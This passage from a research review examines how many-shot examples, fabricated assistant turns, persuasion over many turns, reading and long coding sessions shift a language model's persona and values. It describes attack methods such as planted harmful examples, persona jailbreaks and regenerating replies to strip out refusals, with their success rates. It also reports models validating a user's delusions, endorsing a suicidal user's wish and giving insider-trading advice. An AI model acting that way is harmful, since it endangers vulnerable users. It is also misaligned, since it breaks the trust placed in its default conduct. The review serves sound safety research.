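The same study also put the harmful answers in real conversation turns, either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool the model had called. Without a request to continue, both versions had almost no effect on Gemini or Grok 4.1, with 0 to 4.8 percent of replies misaligned. On the same questions, Gemini had given misaligned replies more than half the time when the harmful answers formed a block of examples that ended in an open slot.

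Surprisingly, a fabricated history of eight harmful answers under the assistant tag barely affected the model's answers to unrelated questions, although the model received the harmful answers as its own words. This may be because a new user message in a properly formatted conversation closely resembles the dialogues on which developers train the default assistant. The result doesn't show that longer fabricated histories are harmless, since the experiment used only eight examples and tested only unrelated questions.

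With a request to continue, the two models behaved differently.

| Model and subject | Assistant's own turns | Output of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, investments | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, investments | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Whose behaviour the text recorded made a large difference for Grok but little for Gemini. The Grok results are what one would expect if the model were inferring the assistant's character, but they are less certain than the table suggests. The test used only three sets of examples, and the difference between the two columns was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

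The effect also did not appear in several models. In an initial test with investment examples and false beliefs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies. With only 32 replies from each model in each condition, the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect for false beliefs and almost none for investments. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples in the context.

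More examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini. With investment advice, about 40 percent of replies were misaligned after two to eight examples, 27 percent after 16, and between 8 and 14 percent after 32 to 64. Anil and colleagues found that harmful answers kept increasing with the number of examples, but they asked for more of what the examples contained, while Liu and colleagues looked for a change on other subjects. A long run of harmful advice may also make a recent model more likely to recognise the prompt as an attack and refuse. However, Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples they added could have caused the decline.

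A test with retrieved documents suggests that bad behaviour spreads more easily to similar questions than to unrelated ones. For each question, a search system fetched eight documents from a collection in which half were harmful. When asked to continue in the manner of the documents, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 18.8 percent of investment questions and 54.5 percent of sports questions. The rates were 1.0 and 2.6 percent when the documents served as evidence. On broad, unrelated questions, only 4.5 percent of the coherent replies after investment documents were misaligned, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After sports documents, the figure was 50 percent, but it was based on only 22 replies.

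The researchers looked for the mechanism in the activations of GPT-OSS 20B. They found a direction that separated the harmful documents with a request to continue from the other conditions, including on new questions. However, pushing the activations along this direction changed the rate of misaligned replies no more than pushing them along random directions did. The model therefore represents the difference in some way, but there is no evidence that this representation causes the misaligned replies.

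### Characters that harmless facts can evoke

In all these experiments, the examples themselves contain something bad, which the model could simply have copied. Berczi, Kim and colleagues ruled this out in *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 forum post, by giving Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and answers, such as where he was born and what music he liked. No single fact identified him. They then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, asked it five unrelated questions on subjects such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world.

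After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after about ten it nearly always did. Its average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, including many where a persona would make little difference, the average fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

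Copying can't easily explain this, because harmless biographical answers contain no opinions to copy. The model must have connected the facts to a person and drawn on what else it had learned about him in training. The facts also have to be about a person. *Story Imprinting* describes earlier work by other researchers in which fine-tuning on archaic bird names moved models towards a 19th-century persona. When Berczi and colleagues put bird names in the context instead, up to 90 examples produced essentially no shift. Facts about German cities and Israeli dishes also failed to shift the persona.

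Which model was more susceptible depended on the character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but it was much more susceptible to the killer robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator*. After a single example, GPT-4.1 gave villainous answers 44 percent of the time, whereas Llama reached only about 30 percent after 32 examples. If models differed only in how readily they copied, or in how badly they handled long text, the same model should have been more susceptible to both characters. Berczi and colleagues think the difference reflects how strongly each character appears in a model's training data.

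In another experiment, the researchers mixed tagged facts about Hitler with ordinary, untagged answers from an AI assistant. The model gave the Hitler persona's answers to tagged questions and stayed closer to the assistant on untagged ones. When the researchers tagged the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed. A context can therefore support two characters at once, with a surface marker determining which one the model adopts. This result fits neither pure copying nor the idea that the model settles on one speaker for the whole text.

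These results are early. Each measurement rests on 100 replies to only five questions, and one language model did the grading. Berczi and colleagues also report that some replies showed awareness of imitating a persona, and that others referred to the character in the third person. A low alignment score may therefore come partly from replies in which the model is openly playing a part, and the score doesn't distinguish these from replies given in character with no sign of acting.

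### Answers about a single trait

Personality questionnaires can test more finely how coherent the examples must be. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models ten questions with answers meant to make the models less extraverted, and varied the answers. They measured success as a percentage of the largest shift possible on the questionnaire's five-point scale.

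Questions about extraversion with consistently introverted answers shifted the model's extraversion most, up to the full distance. Adding reasons to the answers made no difference. The same questions with random answers produced a shift of 10 to 40 percent. Examples about another trait that correlates with extraversion, such as agreeableness, produced a shift of 1 to 10 percent, and random questions with random answers had no effect.

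The result for random answers fits copying quite well. A model that started at the extraverted end of the scale and then answered at random would end up near the middle, a shift of about half the possible distance. The observed shifts were somewhat smaller. The full shift after consistent answers fits copying and an inferred character equally well, because the examples and the test both concern extraversion.

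The small effect of a related trait is only weak evidence against an inferred character. In studies of people, extraversion and agreeableness correlate at only 0.26, so a disagreeable speaker is only slightly more likely to be introverted, and even a perfect inference about the speaker would change extraversion very little. A better test would use a character whose traits are strongly connected in the training data, as Berczi and colleagues did.

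### Long text with nothing harmful in it

The length explanation is the easiest to test, since researchers can fill the context with harmless material. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded that in some open models the length of the context mattered more than its content. But Dai and Patel found that extra harmless examples made harmful answers less common in Llama 3.1 8B.

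*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The models received harmful and harmless tasks from the public benchmark AgentHarm, with up to 200,000 tokens of filler in most tests. The filler ranged from random tokens to fiction and Wikipedia articles.

The effect of length on refusals of harmful tasks differed between models. With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent at zero tokens to nearly 40 percent at 200,000. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused less as the text grew longer. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10 percent, but the results section gives it as half the starting rate. GPT-5 refused very often at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens and then more as the text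 approached its maximum length.

Long filler also made the models worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Grok's lower refusal rate didn't lead to more harm because the model could no longer complete the tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals had causes other than safety training. A model might decline simply because it has lost track of its task.

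Very long text made these models less reliable and had unpredictable effects on refusals. This doesn't fit the idea that length simply weakens post-training, which would have lowered refusals in every model and left the ability to do tasks about the same. The researchers' budget limited them to these four models, which they reached through commercial services that may have added their own safety filters.

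Filler text has also had little effect on personas. As a control, Sandhan and colleagues filled the context with unrelated code, legal text and gibberish. Across eight models and three questionnaires, this never shifted the traits by more than about 7 percent of the possible distance.

### Where each explanation holds

Copying can explain most of the effect of many-shot conditioning on answers to questions that resemble the examples, including the large effects on trait questionnaires and the insults. This explanation doesn't assume that the model infers a character. Anil and colleagues did not follow the questionnaire and insult examples with ordinary requests for help, so their results can't show whether the model took on a character as well as copying the answers. Models also clearly copy formats, sometimes while refusing the request.

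An inferred character is the better explanation when examples change behaviour that the examples themselves don't show. The evidence for this is good in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B and weaker in Grok 4.1. The effect depends on a familiar character or on a prompt that presents the answers as behaviour to continue, and some recent models didn't show it in small tests. Inferring a character can't be sharply separated from copying, because a habit of recklessness broad enough to affect advice on loneliness is hard to distinguish from a character trait.

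Length can change how often a model refuses, and it may matter more in some open models than in others. But length can't explain why one set of examples works and another of the same length fails.

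## From a written history to pressure across real turns

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers prepared the text that shifted the model. In an ordinary chat, the user types one side of the conversation and the model writes the other. The many-shot results still raise a worry about ordinary chats, namely that a patient user could move a model away from the default assistant a little at a time without fabricating anything. That conclusion depends on four premises:

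1. A model's own earlier replies influence its next reply in the way that planted examples do.
2. The influence of those replies adds up over the conversation.
3. A user can get the model to write replies that fit another persona.
4. Conversations run long enough for the sum to matter.

A researcher who plants examples doesn't need the last two, because she can write any replies she likes, as many as fit in the context window.

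### Replies the model did not write

A planted reply carries the same tag as one the model generated, but it is often text that the model would have been unlikely to generate.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice this. They collected 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted an earlier reply that argued for the opposite choice, and the user asked for one final answer. If the model went back to its usual choice, they called it resistance. In a follow-up question, they also asked the model whether somebody else had written any of its earlier text, and they called a correct "yes" detection.

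Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice in about a third of these trials and went along with the planted reply in the rest. It identified the planted reply as not its own in only about 9 percent of trials, though it never disowned text it had written. In most of the trials where it went back to its usual choice (28 percent of all trials), it still claimed the planted reply as its own.

The preference had survived seven rewordings, but a single planted turn overturned it two times out of three. This supports the first premise, at least when little is at stake. Nobody trained the model hard to prefer indie games, and an assistant that has just recommended something has some reason to stay consistent.

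Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the planted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the planted text contradicted the model's usual choice. A model's ordinary preferences can therefore be enough to return it to its default answer, even when it shows no sign of recognising the tampering.

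Models also rarely mention that a turn isn't their own unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn in ordinary conversations with text from another source, then gave the conversations to 14 models. When the models only had to continue the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. When asked directly, several models spotted replaced turns much better than chance. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time.

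These answers partly reflect superficial cues. Opus 4.5 could tell its own turns from foreign ones in long programming transcripts but hardly at all in chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its answer. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every programming transcript it saw, including most of the successful ones it had written. Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88 percent of planted transcripts in which an assistant behaved badly, but given how readily a model can deny its own work, that figure is hard to interpret without genuine transcripts of the same kind, which the researchers did not have.

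A model's probabilities can also differ between its own text and other text, whatever it answers when asked whether it wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five models' answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without post-training showed no such difference. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

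One of their experiments comes close to a direct comparison of real and fabricated histories. The model read multi-turn conversations in the same chat format that differed only in whether the assistant's turns were its own or came from Qwen 2.5 3B. The activations that track the model's uncertainty pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the two cases, so the model represents the two kinds of history differently. However, the experiment did not measure traits or values. Qwen 2.5 3B is also much smaller than the model being tested, so the two histories probably differed in quality as well as origin.

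A model continues its own text with more certainty, so a genuine reply in another character's voice might commit it more firmly than a planted one would, in which case experiments with fabricated histories understate the risk of a persona shift. But the same certainty favours the default assistant while the conversation stays ordinary. G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B write under eight personas and read the results under each of them, and entropy was lowest when the default assistant was both writer and reader. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could record conversations in which a model changed persona, replace its replies with equivalent ones from another model, and compare what it says next in each version.

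### Adding up over several turns

The clearest multi-turn result on personality comes from Sandhan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o several examples per turn that contradicted the personality assigned in the developer's instructions. The more turns they used, the further the targeted trait shifted, and with enough turns they could push any trait they targeted to its opposite extreme. Other traits shifted too. When the researchers manipulated extraversion in a separate test, its correlation with openness was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in studies of people.

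This is good evidence that effects add up, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. More turns also meant more examples, so the test doesn't show that spreading the same examples over several turns changes anything. The examples were also in the user's messages, so the result is closer to many-shot conditioning spread over several turns than to a model being gradually influenced by its own replies.

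The shifts were also much smaller outside questionnaires. Sandhan and colleagues set up scenarios in tutoring, mental health support and customer service, and had people and GPT-5 judge the replies. The same kind of pressure produced up to about 30 percent of the largest possible shift in the two most susceptible models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, compared with around 80 percent in most models on questionnaires.

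A real turn probably adds less evidence than a planted example does. Many-shot experiments draw each example fresh from a large pool, while consecutive turns of a conversation usually concern the same subject and follow from one another. Three curt replies about one ferry timetable reveal little more about the speaker than the first did, and less than three curt replies about ferries, soup and museums would. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted already discounts later examples, and the discount should be steeper for overlapping turns.

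The order of turns may also matter. When Dai and Patel mixed examples, the latest ones had the most effect. If real turns behave the same way, a user would have to keep up the pressure, because a few ordinary exchanges would weaken the effect of the earlier turns.

### When the model writes its own half

In a real chat, the model writes every assistant turn itself, and at the start it almost certainly answers as the default assistant. The invented case used for the Bayesian formula can illustrate how much difference this makes. The numbers in the calculations that follow are made up.

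In that case, the log-odds of the other persona start at −6, so any one reply has a chance of about 0.25 percent of being in character. If the replies were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in-character reply in 20 turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. But the replies aren't independent, because each friendly, helpful answer is evidence that the speaker is the default assistant. Suppose such an answer lowers the log-odds by as much as an in-character one would raise them, so that they stand at −6 − √n after n default replies. The chance of an in-character reply then falls from 0.25 percent on the first turn to 0.09 percent on the second and 0.003 percent on the twentieth. Over the whole chat, the chance of seeing even one drops to about 0.6 percent.

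Even if the first reply happened to be in character, the log-odds would rise only to −5, and the next reply would have a 0.7 percent chance of being in character.

Waiting for a slip is therefore hopeless, so a user who wants to shift the persona needs replies that the default assistant is willing to give but that fit the other persona somewhat better. In the harbour town example, the user might begin by asking for shorter answers. The evidence from each granted request is limited, though. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the other persona's probability of granting the request to the default assistant's. The other persona's probability can't exceed 1, so if the default assistant grants the request with probability g, the evidence is at most ln(1/g).

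| Chance that the default assistant grants a request | Most evidence from one grant (nats) | Grants needed to move the log-odds from −6 to 0 | Chance that the default assistant grants them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 57 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 9 | 0.20% |
| 10% | 2.30 | 3 | 0.10% |

These figures ignore the discount for later turns, and including it would only increase the number of grants. Even so, the last column never exceeds 0.25 percent, the other persona's starting probability. The requests the assistant readily grants reveal little about who is speaking, and it usually refuses the ones that would reveal a lot.

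The same result follows from a general property of Bayes' rule. If the default assistant grants a request half the time and the other persona always grants it, a grant roughly doubles the probability of the other persona, from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, and a refusal reduces it to zero. The two outcomes are about equally common, so the average stays at 0.25 percent. If a model updated correctly on its own replies, and the user's messages carried no evidence about which persona was speaking, no sequence of requests could raise that average, so small steps would have no advantage over one large one.

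Gradual pressure can therefore work only to the extent that real conversations depart from this ideal, and they do so in several ways.

The user's messages do carry evidence about who is likely to answer, because pre-training text contains many kinds of dialogue and the way one person writes is a clue to who replies. The examples that moved GPT-4o's personality were all in the user's messages, so the model had no chance to refuse them. Wolf and colleagues calculated that a user who writes enough can also outweigh the model's refusals.

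A model may also give too much weight to a reply that it wrote on request. If the default assistant gives a gruff answer 90 percent of the time when a user asks for one, that answer is almost no evidence of a gruff character. But if the model ignored the request, it might treat the answer as ten times as likely to come from the gruff local as from the default assistant, which would add 2.3 to the log-odds. Each granted request would then make further gruff answers more likely. With the same square-root discount as before, the chance of an unrequested gruff answer would rise from 0.25 percent to 2.4 percent after one granted request, 12 percent after three and 52 percent after seven, even though the default assistant would grant all seven requests 48 percent of the time.

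The closest evidence on whether models make this mistake is mixed. When Liu and colleagues labelled bad advice as examples to avoid, the advice had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model's response depends somewhat on why a text is there. But the planted opinions about indie games changed Claude Opus 4.5's final answer most of the time. Neither experiment tested a reply the model had written at a user's request.

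The calculation also assumes that refusals remain in the transcript. If a chat interface lets users discard a reply and request another, they can remove every refusal, leaving a history in which the assistant has agreed to everything. The model wrote all of those replies, but they are no longer a fair sample of how it answers. This makes a real chat more like a fabricated one, even in applications that don't let users write the assistant's turns.

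### Ten rounds of argument

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on pressure in real conversations, because the models in its experiments wrote their own replies. The researchers asked a model a question, had it take part in a conversation, and then asked the question again.

The questions came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests on the edge of what safety training allows. The researchers chose items on which models from two different developers took opposite positions, and paired those models with each other. In the debate condition, each model argued for its own side. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with one of five techniques from social science: relevant information, social norms, appeals to the listener's values, empathy, or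 endorsements by respected figures.

The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured actions by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do, and GPT-5-mini judged which position the decision reflected. The table shows how often each measure changed between the first and second asking. The persuasion figures are for the information technique.

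| Model | Stated belief, debate | Action, debate | Stated belief, persuasion | Action, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in at least 60 percent of cases under every technique. Claude Sonnet 4's rate ranged from 15 percent when its opponent cited respected figures to 29 percent when its opponent appealed to empathy. Geng and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's stability partly to its tendency to refuse the safety requests, which often led it to persuade the other model instead. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, information shifted GPT-5's view by 29 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4's by 20.

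The researchers also tested these two models in conversations of 2 to 10 rounds, using the information and empathy techniques. Stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off. Actions changed less at first, but the changes kept growing as the conversation went on.

The early change in stated beliefs does not look much like the late rise seen in many-shot conditioning. A model that responds to the content of an argument would change its answer after the main points appeared, probably in the first rounds. The slower growth in actions looks more like accumulation. One could separate these explanations by putting all of a persuader's arguments in a single message and comparing the result with the ten-round version. If the total change were the same, the model's own intermediate replies would have contributed little.

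If a model's own replies anchor its position, it should shift less when it has a side to defend. GPT-5 fits this, since it shifted less in debate than under any persuasion technique. DeepSeek V3.1 did the opposite, and Claude Sonnet 4's shift in debate fell within the range of its shifts under persuasion.

The debate and persuasion experiments tested models only on the questions under discussion. A person who hears ten rounds of good arguments about a dilemma may reasonably change her mind about it without becoming a different character. A persona shift would show up in answers to questions that nobody had argued about. The experiments show that a model's stated positions can change within ten rounds of real conversation, which is a narrower finding than a persona shift.

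### Answers that change without pressure

Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Geng and colleagues describe no control in which a model answered again with no conversation in between, or after an unrelated one.

If a model chooses one of two options with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that gives the same answer 90 percent of the time will therefore appear to change its position in 18 percent of cases, and one that gives it 85 percent of the time will appear to do so in 25.5 percent. The effect is largest, at 50 percent, when the model chooses both options equally often.

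Random variation therefore can't account for GPT-5's 72.7 percent, or its rates of 60 percent or more with the other techniques. Its 54.7 percent in debate is only slightly above the ceiling, though it seems unlikely that GPT-5 was answering at random. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B are less certain. A model that was 85 percent consistent would produce their rates of about 25 percent with no persuasion. GPT-OSS-120B's rate also stayed between 22.8 and 24.4 percent in debate and under all five techniques, which could be an effect of simply asking again or of the model reacting to any opposition in the same way.

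The choice of questions makes this worse, because questions on which two models disagree are more likely than others to be close calls, where a model's answer is already unstable.

The closest baseline comes from another part of the study, in which models researched political topics on the web. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its stated answers afterward, so it can be very consistent, at least on familiar policy questions that aren't close calls. On the same topics, its actions changed 9.9 percent of the time after web research and 10.1 percent after reading a long text, even though its stated answers changed much more after reading. The action measure may therefore have a floor of about 10 percent that has little to do with what the model read. That floor would still leave most of the 40 percent in debate and persuasion unexplained. Random variation would also be as large after 2 rounds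 as after 10, so the growth in changed actions probably comes from the conversation.

### Text that nobody argues about

Geng and colleagues also tested whether six models would change their answers when no opponent argued with them. Each model answered 51 questions on policies such as gun control and student debt, read one of 14 political works, and then answered the questions again. Half of the works were conservative, including books by Edmund Burke and Roger Scruton, and half were progressive, including books by Karl Marx and John Rawls. On average, Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4 percent, GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7 percent, and the other three models changed between 12 and 14 percent. The averages were lower, between 1.7 and 10.8 percent, when the models researched the same works on the web instead of reading them.

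Conservative works had much more effect than progressive ones. GPT-5 changed 11 of its 51 answers after reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and one after reading Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The difference reflects GPT-5's initial answers as much as the books, since only 11 of those answers were conservative and a progressive book had few to change.

To find out what in a book caused the change, Geng and colleagues removed the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. After reading conservative works, Grok 4 had changed its answers to 90 percent of a smaller set of questions. With the related sentences removed, it still changed between 83 and 90 percent. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information on a topic. But the related sentences on their own changed between 77 and 90 percent of Grok 4's answers, which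 weakens that contrast. Either part of a book seems to be enough to change this model's answers.

Even so, if a model reads a book with the passages on a subject removed and its views on that subject still shift, this is closer to a change of persona than losing a debate is. The model appears to have picked up an outlook from the book.

This is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that harmful documents had almost no effect on Gemini unless the prompt asked it to continue in the same manner. The difference may arise because Geng and colleagues asked each model to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the work. Each model had therefore written a sympathetic account of the author's outlook in its own turn before it faced the policy questions. The default assistant hardly ever refuses to write a summary, so this would be a case where a request the model readily grants shifts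 its later answers. Geng and colleagues did not test this, but they could by asking the policy questions straight after the book, without the summary.

### How many turns it would take

It took dozens of planted examples to make Claude 2.0 often give harmful answers, but only about eight to make it insult people. If real turns were as effective as planted ones, an afternoon's conversation could change how polite a model is, but changing what it refuses would take far longer. A person who sends one message a minute needs more than two hours to reach 128 turns.

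The user's patience limits a typed conversation, and so does the share of turns that fit the other persona, since turns that don't fit count against it. The context window is rarely the limit, because a million-token window holds 2,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each.

The fourth premise is easier to satisfy when a person doesn't have to type the text. In the reading experiments, the length ranged from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer reading of conservative works generally changed more answers, up to the maximum, while with progressive works the changes came early or not at all. Eighty thousand tokens is less than a tenth of a million-token window, and an agent can read that much in a single task without user input.

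Some assistants have persistent memory, which carries text from one session into the next. Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the conversation or the reading, so their results don't show whether the changes would fade or build up over later sessions.

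## Long sessions in which nobody presses the model

If a model's answers change over a long argument, some of the change might have happened in any conversation of that length. Geng and colleagues' reading experiments suggest this, since the models' stated views changed after they read books that made no demands of them. To isolate the effect of deliberate pressure, researchers need to measure how far a persona shifts as text accumulates without such pressure.

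### Therapy, philosophy, coding and writing

Lu and colleagues turned the main direction among their 275 characters into a scale, the Assistant Axis. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for all the characters that the model played fully and subtracted that average from the one for the default assistant. The projection of an answer's activations onto the resulting direction, or how far they reach along it, measures how close the model is to its default assistant.

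They then had language models play users. For each of four subjects (coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI), they invented five users and generated 20 topics per user. This gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. The three tested models were the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as before, with no system prompt.

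In coding and writing conversations, the models moved a little but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they drifted towards the other end of the axis and finished much lower. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users. Length alone can't explain the difference, because conversations on every subject had the same 15-turn limit.

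The content of the latest message had the most influence on the model's position. The researchers used an embedding of each user message, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to predict the position of the next answer. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant's end. Models moved away from it when users confided distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or demanded that the model describe its inner experience.

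So the drift may mostly reflect conversations that become more emotional or more probing, with the model responding to each message as it comes. The philosophy conversations also aren't entirely free of pressure, because a simulated user who keeps rejecting the model's cautious answers about its own nature is pressing it, though not towards anything harmful. The therapy conversations are a better baseline, because those users mainly want to talk about their problems.

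Ordinary requests can also return a model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several practical explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

### What position on the axis predicts

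To test whether distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 openings. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, in separate conversations. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end, the more often the second was harmful, and openings near that end very rarely led to harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation between openings. The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

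Because these openings assigned a role outright, the correlation doesn't show that a model that drifts during a therapy conversation becomes as harmful as one told to play a character at the same position. The evidence for drifted conversations is a few case studies. Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. Llama failed to recognise a distressed user's suicidal crisis and endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. The users were simulated or were people imitating such behaviour, and the researchers give no rate for such failures.

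The remedy they tested, activation capping, sets a minimum projection on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

In the formula, h is the activations at one layer, v is the axis, and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that assign a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

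The 60 percent figure may be somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best setting in a search over the same kinds of test. For long conversations, the researchers replayed only their case studies, with the user's messages unchanged. In these replays, the capped models answered more cautiously and encouraged contact with other people. None of the three models is a leading one, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similarly constructed direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant.

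### Programming sessions with thousands of steps

A 15-turn chat is short compared with a session in which a programming agent reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions donated by 29 users of the programming agents Claude Code or Codex CLI. The sessions contain between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and the agent often takes many steps per turn.

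To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied its context at a chosen point, added an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not told which text had come before, scored each answer from 0 (speaks as someone with personal tastes) to 3 (speaks fully as a standard assistant). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means drift.

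The main measure uses five questions about the model as a programmer, such as which programming language it likes best. After filler, one model answered that it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python.

The researchers took one session of 9,643 steps and put these questions to 23 models from 10 organisations. They questioned nearly all the models at 12 points in the session. The table shows eight of the models.

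| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | +0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

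The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models, and the median was 0.43, or 14 percent of the scale. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap.

Opus 4.1 had little room to fall because it scored only 0.88 after filler, which means it was already expressing personal tastes. Ding and colleagues treat it as an unexplained exception that does not drift, but another of their tests suggests that the session did affect it. When asked for a single command with nothing around it, Opus 4.1 gave answers 7 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler, much like Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

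The drift affected how models described their relationship with the user more than how they described their identity. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on identity questions, such as what the model is called, and 0.63 on relationship questions, such as whether the model and the user are friends. On simple facts, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero in 21 of the 22 models tested.

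Claude wrote the assistant's side of the session, so most of the 23 models were given a fabricated history of replies they had not written. The test therefore resembles many-shot conditioning, with ordinary coding replies in place of chosen examples. A model from another company might simply pick up Claude's manner of speaking. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test models on sessions the models had produced themselves.

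### Early drift that summaries leave in place

To see when drift begins, the researchers tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 stayed near zero throughout. After the early rises, the gaps fluctuated without growing steadily. They should have grown with session length if every step had added evidence for another persona.

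The larger study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 answered after excerpts from all 57 sessions, found a similar pattern. Drift was present in the first tenth of a session and declined slightly afterwards. Most of these measurements gave the model a fixed window of text, so the context did not grow with position in the session, and the measurements might have missed an effect of length. A check with complete histories found almost no change between start and end (+0.01), but the margin of error was nearly ±0.2.

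Coding agents regularly compact their context, replacing older text with a summary when the window fills up. Compaction removes most of the replies that could have shifted the model away from its default manner, yet the gap changed by only −0.03 on average across 169 compactions, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had chosen as negligible.

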